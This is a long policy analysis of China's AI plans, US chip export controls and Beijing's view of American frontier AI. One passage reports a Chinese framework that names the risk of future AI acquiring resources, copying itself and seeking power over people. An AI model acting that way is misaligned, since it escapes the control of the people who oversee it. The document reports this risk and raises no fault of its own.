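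The opinions contain no target for how capable Chinese models should become.

Ministries then wrote versions for their own fields. The manufacturing version, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), includes a plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises for others to copy. The planning commission and the energy administration issued *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025) for the energy industry, and the *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (also translated by CSET) covers schools.

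### AI in the five-year plan

In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan, up from six in the previous plan. In EUCLERA's translation, one of the plan's eighteen parts covers computing power, algorithms and data, then AI Plus and its regulation. A single clause encourages developers to explore paths towards general AI. The chapter on core technologies has the strongest language, promising "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other fields where China depends on foreign suppliers.

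None of the plan's 20 indicators measures AI adoption. The closest is the share of GDP from core digital industries, which is meant to rise from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent by 2030, but this target is "anticipatory", meaning a forecast the government hopes will come true. So the national plan does not require officials to meet the 70 and 90 per cent goals, the best-known numbers in Chinese AI policy.

Readers disagree about the plan's mood. Caixin's commentary calls its tone on AI "remarkably subdued" compared with the industry's success. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing for DigiChina, sees AI as the organising logic of a broad industrial transformation. Researchers quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) noticed a new confidence after a previous plan whose drafters had mainly feared falling too far behind the United States. The text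 partly supports each reading. AI appears in the chapters on future industries, university courses and public tenders as well as in the part on digital development, but the commitments on infrastructure are cautious. For example, the plan promises only feasibility studies for the largest computing clusters and calls for data centres to be built in an "orderly" way.

That caution has a recent cause. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes how local governments raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking whether they had enough power or customers. Many state bodies also run their own machines instead of renting from a large cloud company. By the measure she cites, only about 28 per cent of Chinese organisations' computing is in the cloud, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States, so scarce AI chips are scattered among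 small sites that use them inefficiently. To address this, the plan calls for a national network to send work to idle machines and for greater use of public cloud services. Schaefer says the state chose this approach because it can do little more to speed up chip engineering but can reduce waste.

Arcesati is more sceptical of the whole strategy in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German research institute MERICS. She sees a large bet on robots and other AI systems, with a good deal of hype and no guarantee of success. The plan itself gives her doubts some support, since it lists weak demand, strained local finances and pressure on jobs among China's problems. A company short of orders may not spend money on AI just because a ministry recommends it.

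### How a plan becomes conduct

A Chinese national plan works mainly through officials' careers and companies' costs. Under the five-year plan, regions and departments report on its goals to the Party's Central Committee, and their leaders' promotion depends partly on assessed performance. Provinces and their cities therefore write their own AI plans, usually with numbers that the national text lacks. At the national level, the industry ministry followed the 2017 plan within months with an action plan to 2020 that set concrete measures of progress (translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*, 2018). The data-centre glut shows the weakness of this method, since officials can meet a target by building something that nobody needs.

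The third phase of the national chip fund, created in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, and a separate AI fund of about 60 billion yuan followed in early 2025. Banks supply more money than these funds. Triolo reports that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some large banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30 per cent. Most of that money is unrelated to frontier models.

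The state also lowers the price of computing. The five-year plan supports leasing and encourages governments to buy computing services, and some cities give small firms vouchers to rent processing power. According to Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, energy subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half at some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. A less efficient chip needs more power for the same work, so cheap electricity offsets one of its main disadvantages.

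Sun cites a Finance Ministry proposal that would also favour domestic products in procurement, by discounting their prices by 20 per cent when officials compare bids. A Chinese server offered at 110 yuan would count as 88 and beat a foreign one at 100. A domestic seller could charge up to a quarter more than its foreign rival before losing on price. This would give AI companies that want hospitals, schools and ministries as customers more reason to support Chinese chips.

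Registration with the Cyberspace Administration gives the state a different kind of control. To register a public chatbot, a developer has to show how it selected training data and how the model handles forbidden subjects. The 2024 technical standard for these assessments requires at least 2,000 test questions, plus at least 500 that the model should refuse. When tested on a sample of the second set, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent. The rules on generative AI exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public, so a laboratory can train what it likes and needs to register a model only when it wants to release it publicly.

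### Development and security

Chinese leaders describe their approach to regulation with the phrase "development and security". In the five-year plan, it is a general economic principle that China should strengthen security as it develops and develop in secure conditions. Xi applied it to AI in Shanghai in July 2026, when he promised better laws, technical standards and ethical guidelines to keep the technology "safe, reliable and controllable", according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

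The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety from accidents and security against enemies, as CSET's translators explain in a note to the AI Plus opinions. Problems of *anquan* include a model that invents medical advice, a chip that Washington can withhold, and a chatbot that criticises the Party. The five-year plan puts political security first among national security tasks, which include protecting state power and official ideology. A promise of "AI security" may be a promise to work on the dangers Western safety researchers worry about, as foreign readers sometimes assume, but the phrase alone doesn't establish that.

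A Chinese national standards committee on cybersecurity published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework separates risks inherent in the technology, such as models no one can explain and poisoned training data, from risks in its use, such as cyberattacks and propaganda. It also raises the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power over people. The revised version gives more attention to loss of control and to the misuse of open-weight models. The framework proposes technical and management measures for each type of risk, but they are only guidance, and the committee cannot compel laboratories to adopt them.

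The government is more cautious about restraining the industry with binding rules. Zhang describes a practice the plan calls "trigger-based regulation", in which regulators let companies go ahead until a concrete harm appears, then act. This helped Chinese internet companies grow, and she sees the same tolerance towards generative AI. She also warns that a long permissive period can end in a sudden crackdown that frightens investors. Where existing law would keep a product off the market, as with self-driving cars, officials open limited test zones first and write liability rules as they learn.

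### An AI order with China at the centre

China promotes the same combination abroad, but there it argues for other countries' right to develop AI instead of its own. In October 2023 Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China asserted that all countries have equal rights to develop AI and opposed exclusive blocs and technology barriers that hold others back. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, treats the action plan and AI Plus together as a continuation of the 2017 roadmap.

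Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the organisation, known as WAICO, in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review names Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among them. None of these countries has a company at the frontier of AI. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes the agreement as a treaty, which states usually have to ratify before it binds them. WAICO's budget and voting rules will matter more than the signing.

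Xi opened the conference the next day by calling WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development". He presented it as a response to the wishes of the Global South and offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended and called the organisation a natural development of Xi's 2023 initiative. His presence helped China because the AI Plus opinions support the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, yet WAICO is outside the UN system and based in Shanghai. China can reply that the WAICO agreement upholds the UN Charter and that a separate body can move faster, though governments that join will still be aware that China is the host.

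Open-source AI is the most practical part of China's offer. AI Plus calls AI an "international public good" and promotes accessible open-source technology. The five-year plan adds a cooperation platform for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and encourages building computing facilities abroad. China also works through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and Xi told the group's 2024 summit in Kazan that China had set up an AI cooperation centre for it. A ministry in Ethiopia can download a Chinese model, adapt it to Amharic and keep running it even if relations with China worsen, though it will probably still want Chinese engineers, cloud services and, eventually, chips.

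Chinese open-source diplomacy resembles the American export programme more than the two governments' language suggests. Both governments hope that foreign users will adopt their technology and then their standards.

### Intelligentised warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) also plans to apply AI widely. Its doctrine describes modernisation in three overlapping stages: mechanisation, meaning tanks, ships and aircraft; informatisation, which links them through networks; and intelligentisation, in which AI helps to find targets, coordinate unmanned weapons and speed up commanders' decisions. The five-year plan directs the armed forces to pursue all three at once, and Janes, the defence publisher, interprets it as giving priority to the shift towards "intelligentised" warfare. The plan includes unmanned combat forces, defences against enemy ones, and measures to make it easier for the military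 to use civilian technology. The 2017 plan had already called for technology transfer in both directions, which it called civil-military integration. These documents set out aims but don't give numbers of systems. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has had little chance to test its software in one.

### Do plans steer the laboratories?

How well a Chinese plan works as a forecast depends partly on whether private developers act on it, and there is a good argument that the plans mostly follow the developers. When the 2017 plan appeared, DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) described self-driving projects, chatbot start-ups and a surge of private investment already under way. That autumn the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech company iFlytek to lead national AI platforms. Of the four, only Alibaba is now usually named among the developers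 of China's best models. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot were both founded in 2023. The State Council endorsed open source enthusiastically in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek's R1 drew wide attention for its publicly available weights, although the 2017 plan already listed openness as a principle.

Even the new five-year plan can be read as an admission that officials choose badly, because it promises leading companies more freedom to choose technical methods and partners on state projects. In the 2026 forum, Ben Murphy of CSET traces this promise to the old problem of too many Chinese discoveries coming from state universities whose researchers have little contact with the market.

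Sun argues that plans do steer companies, though indirectly. The state does not have to order a company to use a particular chip if it can make that chip the cheapest choice. Zhipu, the developer now called Z.AI, adapted its models to chips from Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon before the five-year plan was final, because compatibility had become a practical condition for large public contracts. Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips. Both companies can describe these as commercial decisions, but both moved in the direction Beijing wanted. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, similarly reports that Beijing has pressed laboratories to use domestic hardware but has not applied the same pressure to how they train their models.

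The two readings are compatible if they apply to different decisions. The state has strong powers over hardware, public-sector customers and what chatbots may tell the public, and it uses them. There is much less evidence that it chooses model designs or research directions, and the rise of DeepSeek suggests otherwise. Sun's account leaves open what would happen if the subsidised chips proved to be a technical dead end, since all the companies that chose them for the subsidies would have made the same mistake.

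So far, the interests of the Chinese government and AI developers have mostly coincided. Publishing model weights brought DeepSeek users and prestige, and gave the government something to offer in Shanghai. The export limits proposed in October 2026 could create a conflict if a developer wants to publish a model that the government would rather keep in China.

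## How Washington sees Chinese frontier AI

American officials read China's plans as a bid to overtake the United States. In its March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) ranked China as the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". The State Council's 2017 plan set the same date but named no country to displace, so the agencies were inferring China's intent, and their public text gives no grounds for the inference. Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US* quoted their more formal wording from a year earlier, that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. In American intelligence writing, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 per cent.

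The 2026 assessment has only about a page on AI. The agencies say China is using its talent, data, state funding and foreign partnerships to spread AI at scale. They do not estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones or discuss whether China's leaders want AGI, though they may do both in classified papers. Some senators evidently want more information. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), still only a bill, would require cabinet secretaries to report to Congress every year on China's advanced AI and the chips it depends on. The Pentagon went a little further than the assessment in its December 2025 report on China's military, where it judged that Chinese progress on language and reasoning models during 2024 had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones.

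### What DeepSeek's R1 changed

Until January 2025, most official assessments of Chinese AI started with China's access to computing power. The chip controls of October 2022 were based on the expectation that Chinese developers would fall behind as American companies trained on ever larger clusters. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, estimated that the United States was two or three years ahead.

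The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. In November 2024, its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Commission defined AGI as systems that equal or surpass people in every kind of thinking. Private companies would do the work under long-term government contracts. Critics objected that the Commission had shown little evidence of a comparable Chinese project.

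DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and in DeepSeek's tests it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released a preview version of o1 about four months earlier.

The price attracted even more attention than the test scores. In a paper on V3, the model from which it built R1, DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure excluded research, failed experiments, salaries, the purchase of the chips and the later training that turned V3 into R1. It is plausible as the price of one training run. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported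 chip time, each chip would have had to perform about 330 trillion operations a second, which the Nvidia H800s that DeepSeek used can do. The run was also about thirty times too small to meet the threshold in Biden's 2023 reporting requirement, had it applied in China, so anyone monitoring only very large training runs would have missed it.

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. In June David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said China might be only three to six months behind the United States.

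Officials who agreed that Chinese engineers were better than they had thought could still disagree about chips. In April 2025 an investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that DeepSeek sent American users' data to China, slanted its answers towards Party propaganda, had very probably trained on the outputs of American models, and relied on tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. By this account, R1 owed much of its success to American technology, and the remedy was stricter enforcement of export controls. However, DeepSeek's own paper reports using H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Their use is better evidence that the first controls were too loose than that chips were smuggled.

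In a report on the chip supply chain, the House Select Committee acknowledges that China has some of the best AI engineers in the world. It attributes China's weaker chips, dependence on foreign cloud computing and lagging models to poor chipmaking equipment, and complains that Washington has not fully used this advantage.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, meanwhile, changed its advice. The ten priority recommendations of its 2025 report, listed in The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, include a national goal for quantum computing but no AGI project, although one recommendation on the technology race is classified. The Commission also proposed renting controlled chips to foreign customers through the cloud instead of selling them, which would let providers monitor customers and cut off their access. The Commission's *Two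 Loops* (2026), published by a working group in March, warns that because open models need less compute to deploy, Chinese factories can use them widely and collect industrial data that rivals lack. Even successful controls on training compute might not prevent that.

In its newest report, of 18 November 2026, the Commission returned to hardware and wrote that the People's Liberation Army was actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays CNBC's coverage. Huawei and Cambricon still trailed Nvidia, and the Commission attributed the remaining gap in computing power mainly to American controls. It also found that Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere. This exposes a weakness in its advice of the year before, because renting gives Washington control only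 if somebody checks who the customers are. *Chip Nvidia, l’esercito cinese li cerca per le armi IA* (2026), from the Italian news agency AGI, cites a Reuters analysis that found more than $3 billion worth of computing projects in China running on restricted Nvidia chips.

### Keeping the lead by denying China chips

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, argued in December 2025 that America leads "due in large part to our dominance of global compute power". He and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, were promoting a bill to freeze for at least 30 months Chinese access at the level of chips then allowed, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Coons wanted the next generation of models "built at home by American companies".

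David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who had worked on technology for Trump's National Security Council, gave Congress figures to support this argument in June 2026. He testified that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei also makes few of its best chips. Feith cited estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American production in 2026 would be equivalent to about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei's to 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2 per cent as much.

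If those figures are right, China cannot soon replace the chips that the US withholds, and a Chinese lab that learns to train on fewer chips will still not have enough for experiments and for serving users. An American lead of a few years could be decisive if AI transforms military and economic power in that time, but it matters less if Huawei has a decade to catch up.

### Selling chips so that China builds on American technology

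Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for selling chips to China more often than anyone, and his company stood to gain from the sales. Before meeting Republican senators in December 2025, he told reporters that he supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". But he also said that restrictions had not slowed China and that Chinese customers would refuse deliberately weakened chips. "We should offer the most competitive chips we can to the Chinese market," he said (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, a Republican on the committee Huang was meeting, told reporters that he did not consider Huang an objective source.

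Sacks cared about market share and saw a world running on Huawei chips and DeepSeek models as defeat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said more bluntly in July 2025 that the aim of selling China older chips was to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

The addiction would come largely from software. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA tools, and moving their work to Huawei's chips takes time and causes errors. Few Chinese developers will choose to work through the faults in Huawei's software while they can buy Nvidia's chips. Once they lose that option, they have to find those faults, and each fix makes Huawei's chips easier to sell in China and abroad. Nvidia also loses revenue that would have paid for its next designs, and Washington can no longer threaten to cut off the supply in a crisis.

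In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. He sees the same thing happening in chips, citing Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The comparison is imperfect because foreign companies could make their own satellite parts, while Chinese chipmakers have no substitute for ASML's best machines.

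His figures and Feith's are compatible. At its early 2026 pace, Huawei would ship about 1.1 million chips that year. If a top Nvidia chip does the work of five to eight Huawei chips, that equals about 140,000 to 230,000 Nvidia chips, which overlaps with the upper end of Feith's range but is still only 2 or 3 per cent of American output. Huawei is growing fast in its home market, but the total computing power it supplies is still tiny. Supporters of selling chips to China worry about that growth, while opponents want to exploit China's shortage before it ends.

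The argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China also holds only if China stays dependent on them. Beijing has a policy of self-reliance, so it could buy the chips now and still replace them later.

### The charge that Washington misreads China

In April 2026, the House Select Committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, testified that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). He said China is building every layer of AI, from chips to applications, and wants to put the technology to use.

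If Chan is right, both chip policies are aimed at the wrong thing. The United States could keep the best models for years while Chinese companies used slightly worse ones to run cheaper factories, design better batteries and sell robots to the rest of the world. Denying China chips would do little to prevent this, and selling them might speed it up. Washington would do better to compare how fast the two economies adopt AI. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, makes a related complaint, that American policy has fixated on chips, the cloud and models while China positions itself lower in the supply chain.

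This view has more support in official writing than in policy. The intelligence agencies stress Chinese adoption, and the Commission's working group treated industrial data as a strategic asset in its own right. But neither shares Chan's conclusion about AGI, and a government that wants AI mainly for its factories may still want the best model if it can get it. On 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks with China should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He was talking about managing risk and expected the competition to continue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

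### How the case for selling lost ground in 2026

Supporters of chip sales to China began 2026 with the advantage. In December 2025 the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line. The same month, under pressure from Nvidia and the White House, congressional leaders removed the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips.

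Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then proposed the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review chip exports much as it reviews arms sales. Sacks endorsed a post accusing the bill of limiting Trump's authority. Mast replied that Sacks could advise selling H200s to China but that he himself would "advise the opposite", according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, so the White House was already more isolated than the defence bill had suggested.

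Sacks left his post during the year. Huang lost much of his credibility in November, when he admitted an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the smuggling suspicions. American intelligence officials believed she was a Chinese asset, which Beijing denies. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) treated his departure as the loss of the most influential corporate voice in the dispute. Nvidia's directors reinstated him on 23 November under pressure from Trump and Vice President Vance, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List the same day.

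The affair drew attention to the chip sales the administration had licensed. Records Mast released on 19 November show that by 11 May Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Even if each chip had only a fifth of a B300's computing power, together they would have exceeded the highest estimate Feith cited for Huawei's entire 2026 output. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 sales to China. The licences therefore show what the administration was willing to allow, but they had not yet tested whether sales would make China dependent.

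At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but blamed companies several steps removed from Nvidia's customers, as CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reported. The smuggling supports the case for enforcement, but it doesn't settle Huang's original claim that legal sales would keep China dependent. Few senators, however, were still willing to hear it from him.

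### The bills in early December

On the day of the hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to put three chip measures in the final defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* quotes unnamed sources who said he was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed. The table shows the position on 4 December 2026, before the negotiators had published the text.

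| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict Chinese use of such chips in foreign data centres | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Seek allies' agreement to tighter limits on chipmaking equipment for China, then apply American controls abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
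| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce require licences for remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House; not among the three |

The Overwatch Act has grown tougher since January. Mast's original bill would have required Commerce to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences and let Congress block a licence by joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). A president can veto such a resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale with one. The tougher version writes a ban into the statute, so Congress would not need to vote again to block licences. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the ban in a November draft as permanent.

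Equipment makers won a concession in the MATCH Act. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have banned this work. The Remote Access Security Act would reduce doubt about BIS's authority for its November rule, and the Overwatch Act's remote access provisions could also reduce it somewhat.

The White House has not repeated its campaign of 2025. Officials added the language on foreign data centres to the Overwatch Act and gave technical advice on the MATCH Act without endorsing either, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Trump has said several times that China should not have Blackwell chips. Both houses still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and Trump has to sign it. If the measures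 are dropped again, they may get another chance from January, when Democrats will control both houses. Hakeem Jeffries, their likely Speaker, has said he strongly supports the chip restrictions.

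## How Beijing sees American frontier AI

Washington's two camps disagree about selling chips to China, but both want Chinese developers to trail American companies or depend on them. Chinese officials have noticed this shared aim. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that senior figures in Beijing were offended by Howard Lutnick's remark about getting China's developers "addicted" to American technology. Regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip he was talking about.

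Beijing's official position is that American AI policy exists to hold China back. Chinese officials and scholars also attribute the policy to infighting and companies' pursuit of profit, measure Chinese models against American ones, and fear that American models could be used as weapons. Many hold several of these views at once.

### Whose view it is

Xi Jinping's speeches and the official accounts of Politburo meetings are the best evidence of what the leadership thinks, but they seldom mention American AI directly. The next best evidence is ministers' signed articles in Party and government journals. Ministers are unlikely to contradict the leadership in these articles, but they also have their own ministries to promote, and the head of an intelligence service has a strong incentive to find foreign threats. Foreign Ministry spokespeople deliver an agreed line, which shows what Beijing wants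 foreigners to hear.

Scholars have more freedom, but state newspapers choose which of them to quote. Some scholars also work for the state. Western researchers generally regard the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large Beijing think tank, as an arm of the Ministry of State Security. Its staff write papers for officials that outsiders never see, so their public essays may contain only the advice considered fit to publish. Company founders and engineers are good sources on the mood of the industry but not on that of the Politburo.

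Nobody outside the Chinese party-state can tell whether Xi expects AI to surpass human intelligence within a few years, what his intelligence services have told him about unreleased American models, or how much of it he believes.

### Three shocks, 2016 to 2023

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, a game that originated in China. A later version beat Ke Jie, the Chinese world number one, in the town of Wuzhen in May 2017, and censors told Chinese websites not to show the match live. In July 2017 two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment".

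AlphaGo probably helped officials who already wanted a national AI programme to get one. The State Council's plan came out two months after the Wuzhen match, too soon for that match to have caused it, and four agencies had already issued an AI plan in May 2016.

The second shock was the October 2022 chip rules. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies, including advanced chips. The Foreign Ministry accused Washington of using export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In March 2023 Xi told business delegates that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He rarely criticises the United States by name, so this is much stronger evidence of the leadership's view than years of complaints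 from spokespeople.

ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks after the chip rules. Asked about it the following March, the science minister, Wang Zhigang, frankly admitted that it was a better product, comparing AI development to football, in which everyone dribbles and shoots but few do it as well as Lionel Messi. China Daily, a state newspaper, had meanwhile warned that ChatGPT could help the American government spread disinformation, and both reactions have lasted.

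### Containment

The current official wording is close to that of 2022. When the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips in November 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In September, China's Commerce Ministry had responded to American charges that Chinese companies were copying American models. It said the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry" (Associated Press, 2026).

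State Security Minister Chen Yixin had gone further a year earlier, in an article summarised by Jiang (2025) in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*. Chen described efforts by certain countries to suppress China's cyber industry and block its cooperation abroad as the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity, a view that would make a chip ban a threat much as hacking is.

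China reacted in a similar way to the American AI Action Plan of July 2025. Three days after the plan was published, Premier Li Qiang told the Shanghai AI conference that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He named neither the plan nor the United States, and his staff had surely prepared most of the speech before the plan came out. A more pointed response came on 31 July, when the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for advanced chips to carry tracking devices. The Action Plan had also recommended exploring chips that can verify their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but Chinese officials could now point to American proposals for something similar.

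There is good evidence for the containment reading, since American officials have said openly that they want to deny China advanced computing power. Commerce's licences for large chip sales to China are harder to reconcile with it, because a government that wanted only to hold China back would not have granted them. Chinese sceptics can answer that Lutnick had already explained the purpose of such sales.

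### Infighting and profit

Another Chinese explanation centers on US domestic politics and commercial interests. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times, a Party tabloid, that the November rule was hasty and reflected domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles". He argued that the Commerce Department wanted to prove to Congress and the rest of the government that it had not gone soft. He also noted that the rule exempts eligible American companies while restricting foreign ones, which suggested to him that commercial advantage was part of the motive.

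American reporting on the quarrel between Scott Bessent and Lutnick supports much of this. But the explanation fits poorly with containment, although the newspaper printed both in one article. Beijing gains little by making concessions if Washington has a settled plan to keep China down, but if departments and companies are fighting over policy, it can wait for the balance to shift or appeal directly to Trump. Chinese leaders seem to have kept the second possibility open. They wanted to preserve a fairly warm atmosphere before Xi's September visit to Washington, according to unnamed sources in *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, an August 2026 Bloomberg report in The Business Times.

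Chinese scholars also disagree about who controls the American companies. Li Yan, who runs the president's office at CICIR, thinks Washington has let capital lead and allowed a few firms, and sometimes individuals, to decide the technology's direction (Li (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*). Wu Xinbo, director of American studies at Fudan University, worries that the same firms can collect customers' data and pass it to the American government or military. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits Li's view better, since the company refused the military's terms and went to court, but Chinese security officials still have to plan for the companies that cooperate.

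### The standard to match

Chinese engineers admire the work of American AI companies despite suspicion of the companies themselves. Anthropic bars users in China, some of whom call Claude "anti-China AI" because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports chip controls. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that programmers use it anyway. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* found that many of those who get around the ban consider Claude the most capable assistant in the world.

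Some of this admiration is mixed with anxiety. After Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the Chinese start-up publication Founder Park argued that weaker laboratories might no longer be able to count on access to the best models. While those models were on sale, a weaker laboratory could study their answers and learn how they solved problems. If leading companies kept their best models private and used them to build better ones, the others might not even know what they were trying to copy. Founder Park said it was an illusion that other companies, especially Chinese ones, would soon catch up.

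Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who founded Z.AI, predicted in June that a Chinese model in Mythos's class would appear before the first quarter of 2027, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*.

### Mythos as a weapon

Anthropic's Mythos can find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave a limited version to about a dozen large American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, for defensive use. No Chinese company was among them. In a commentary translated by ChinaTalk, China-based analysts at the consultancy IDC explained that this matters because Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies run much of the same open-source software as American ones. A company with access to Mythos can find and repair a flaw early, while a Chinese company stays exposed until it finds the flaw itself.

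Part of that disadvantage is only delay, because anyone can install a fix to open-source software once its maintainers publish it. The delay can still be dangerous, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. The American partners also have no reason to check software that only Chinese organisations use.

Li Yan called the arrangement an "exclusive AI club" and treated it as another reason for China to build its own technology. His essay was partly diplomacy, since he published it in English in June on a website for foreign readers. Its argument for self-reliance also matches what Chinese leaders tell domestic audiences.

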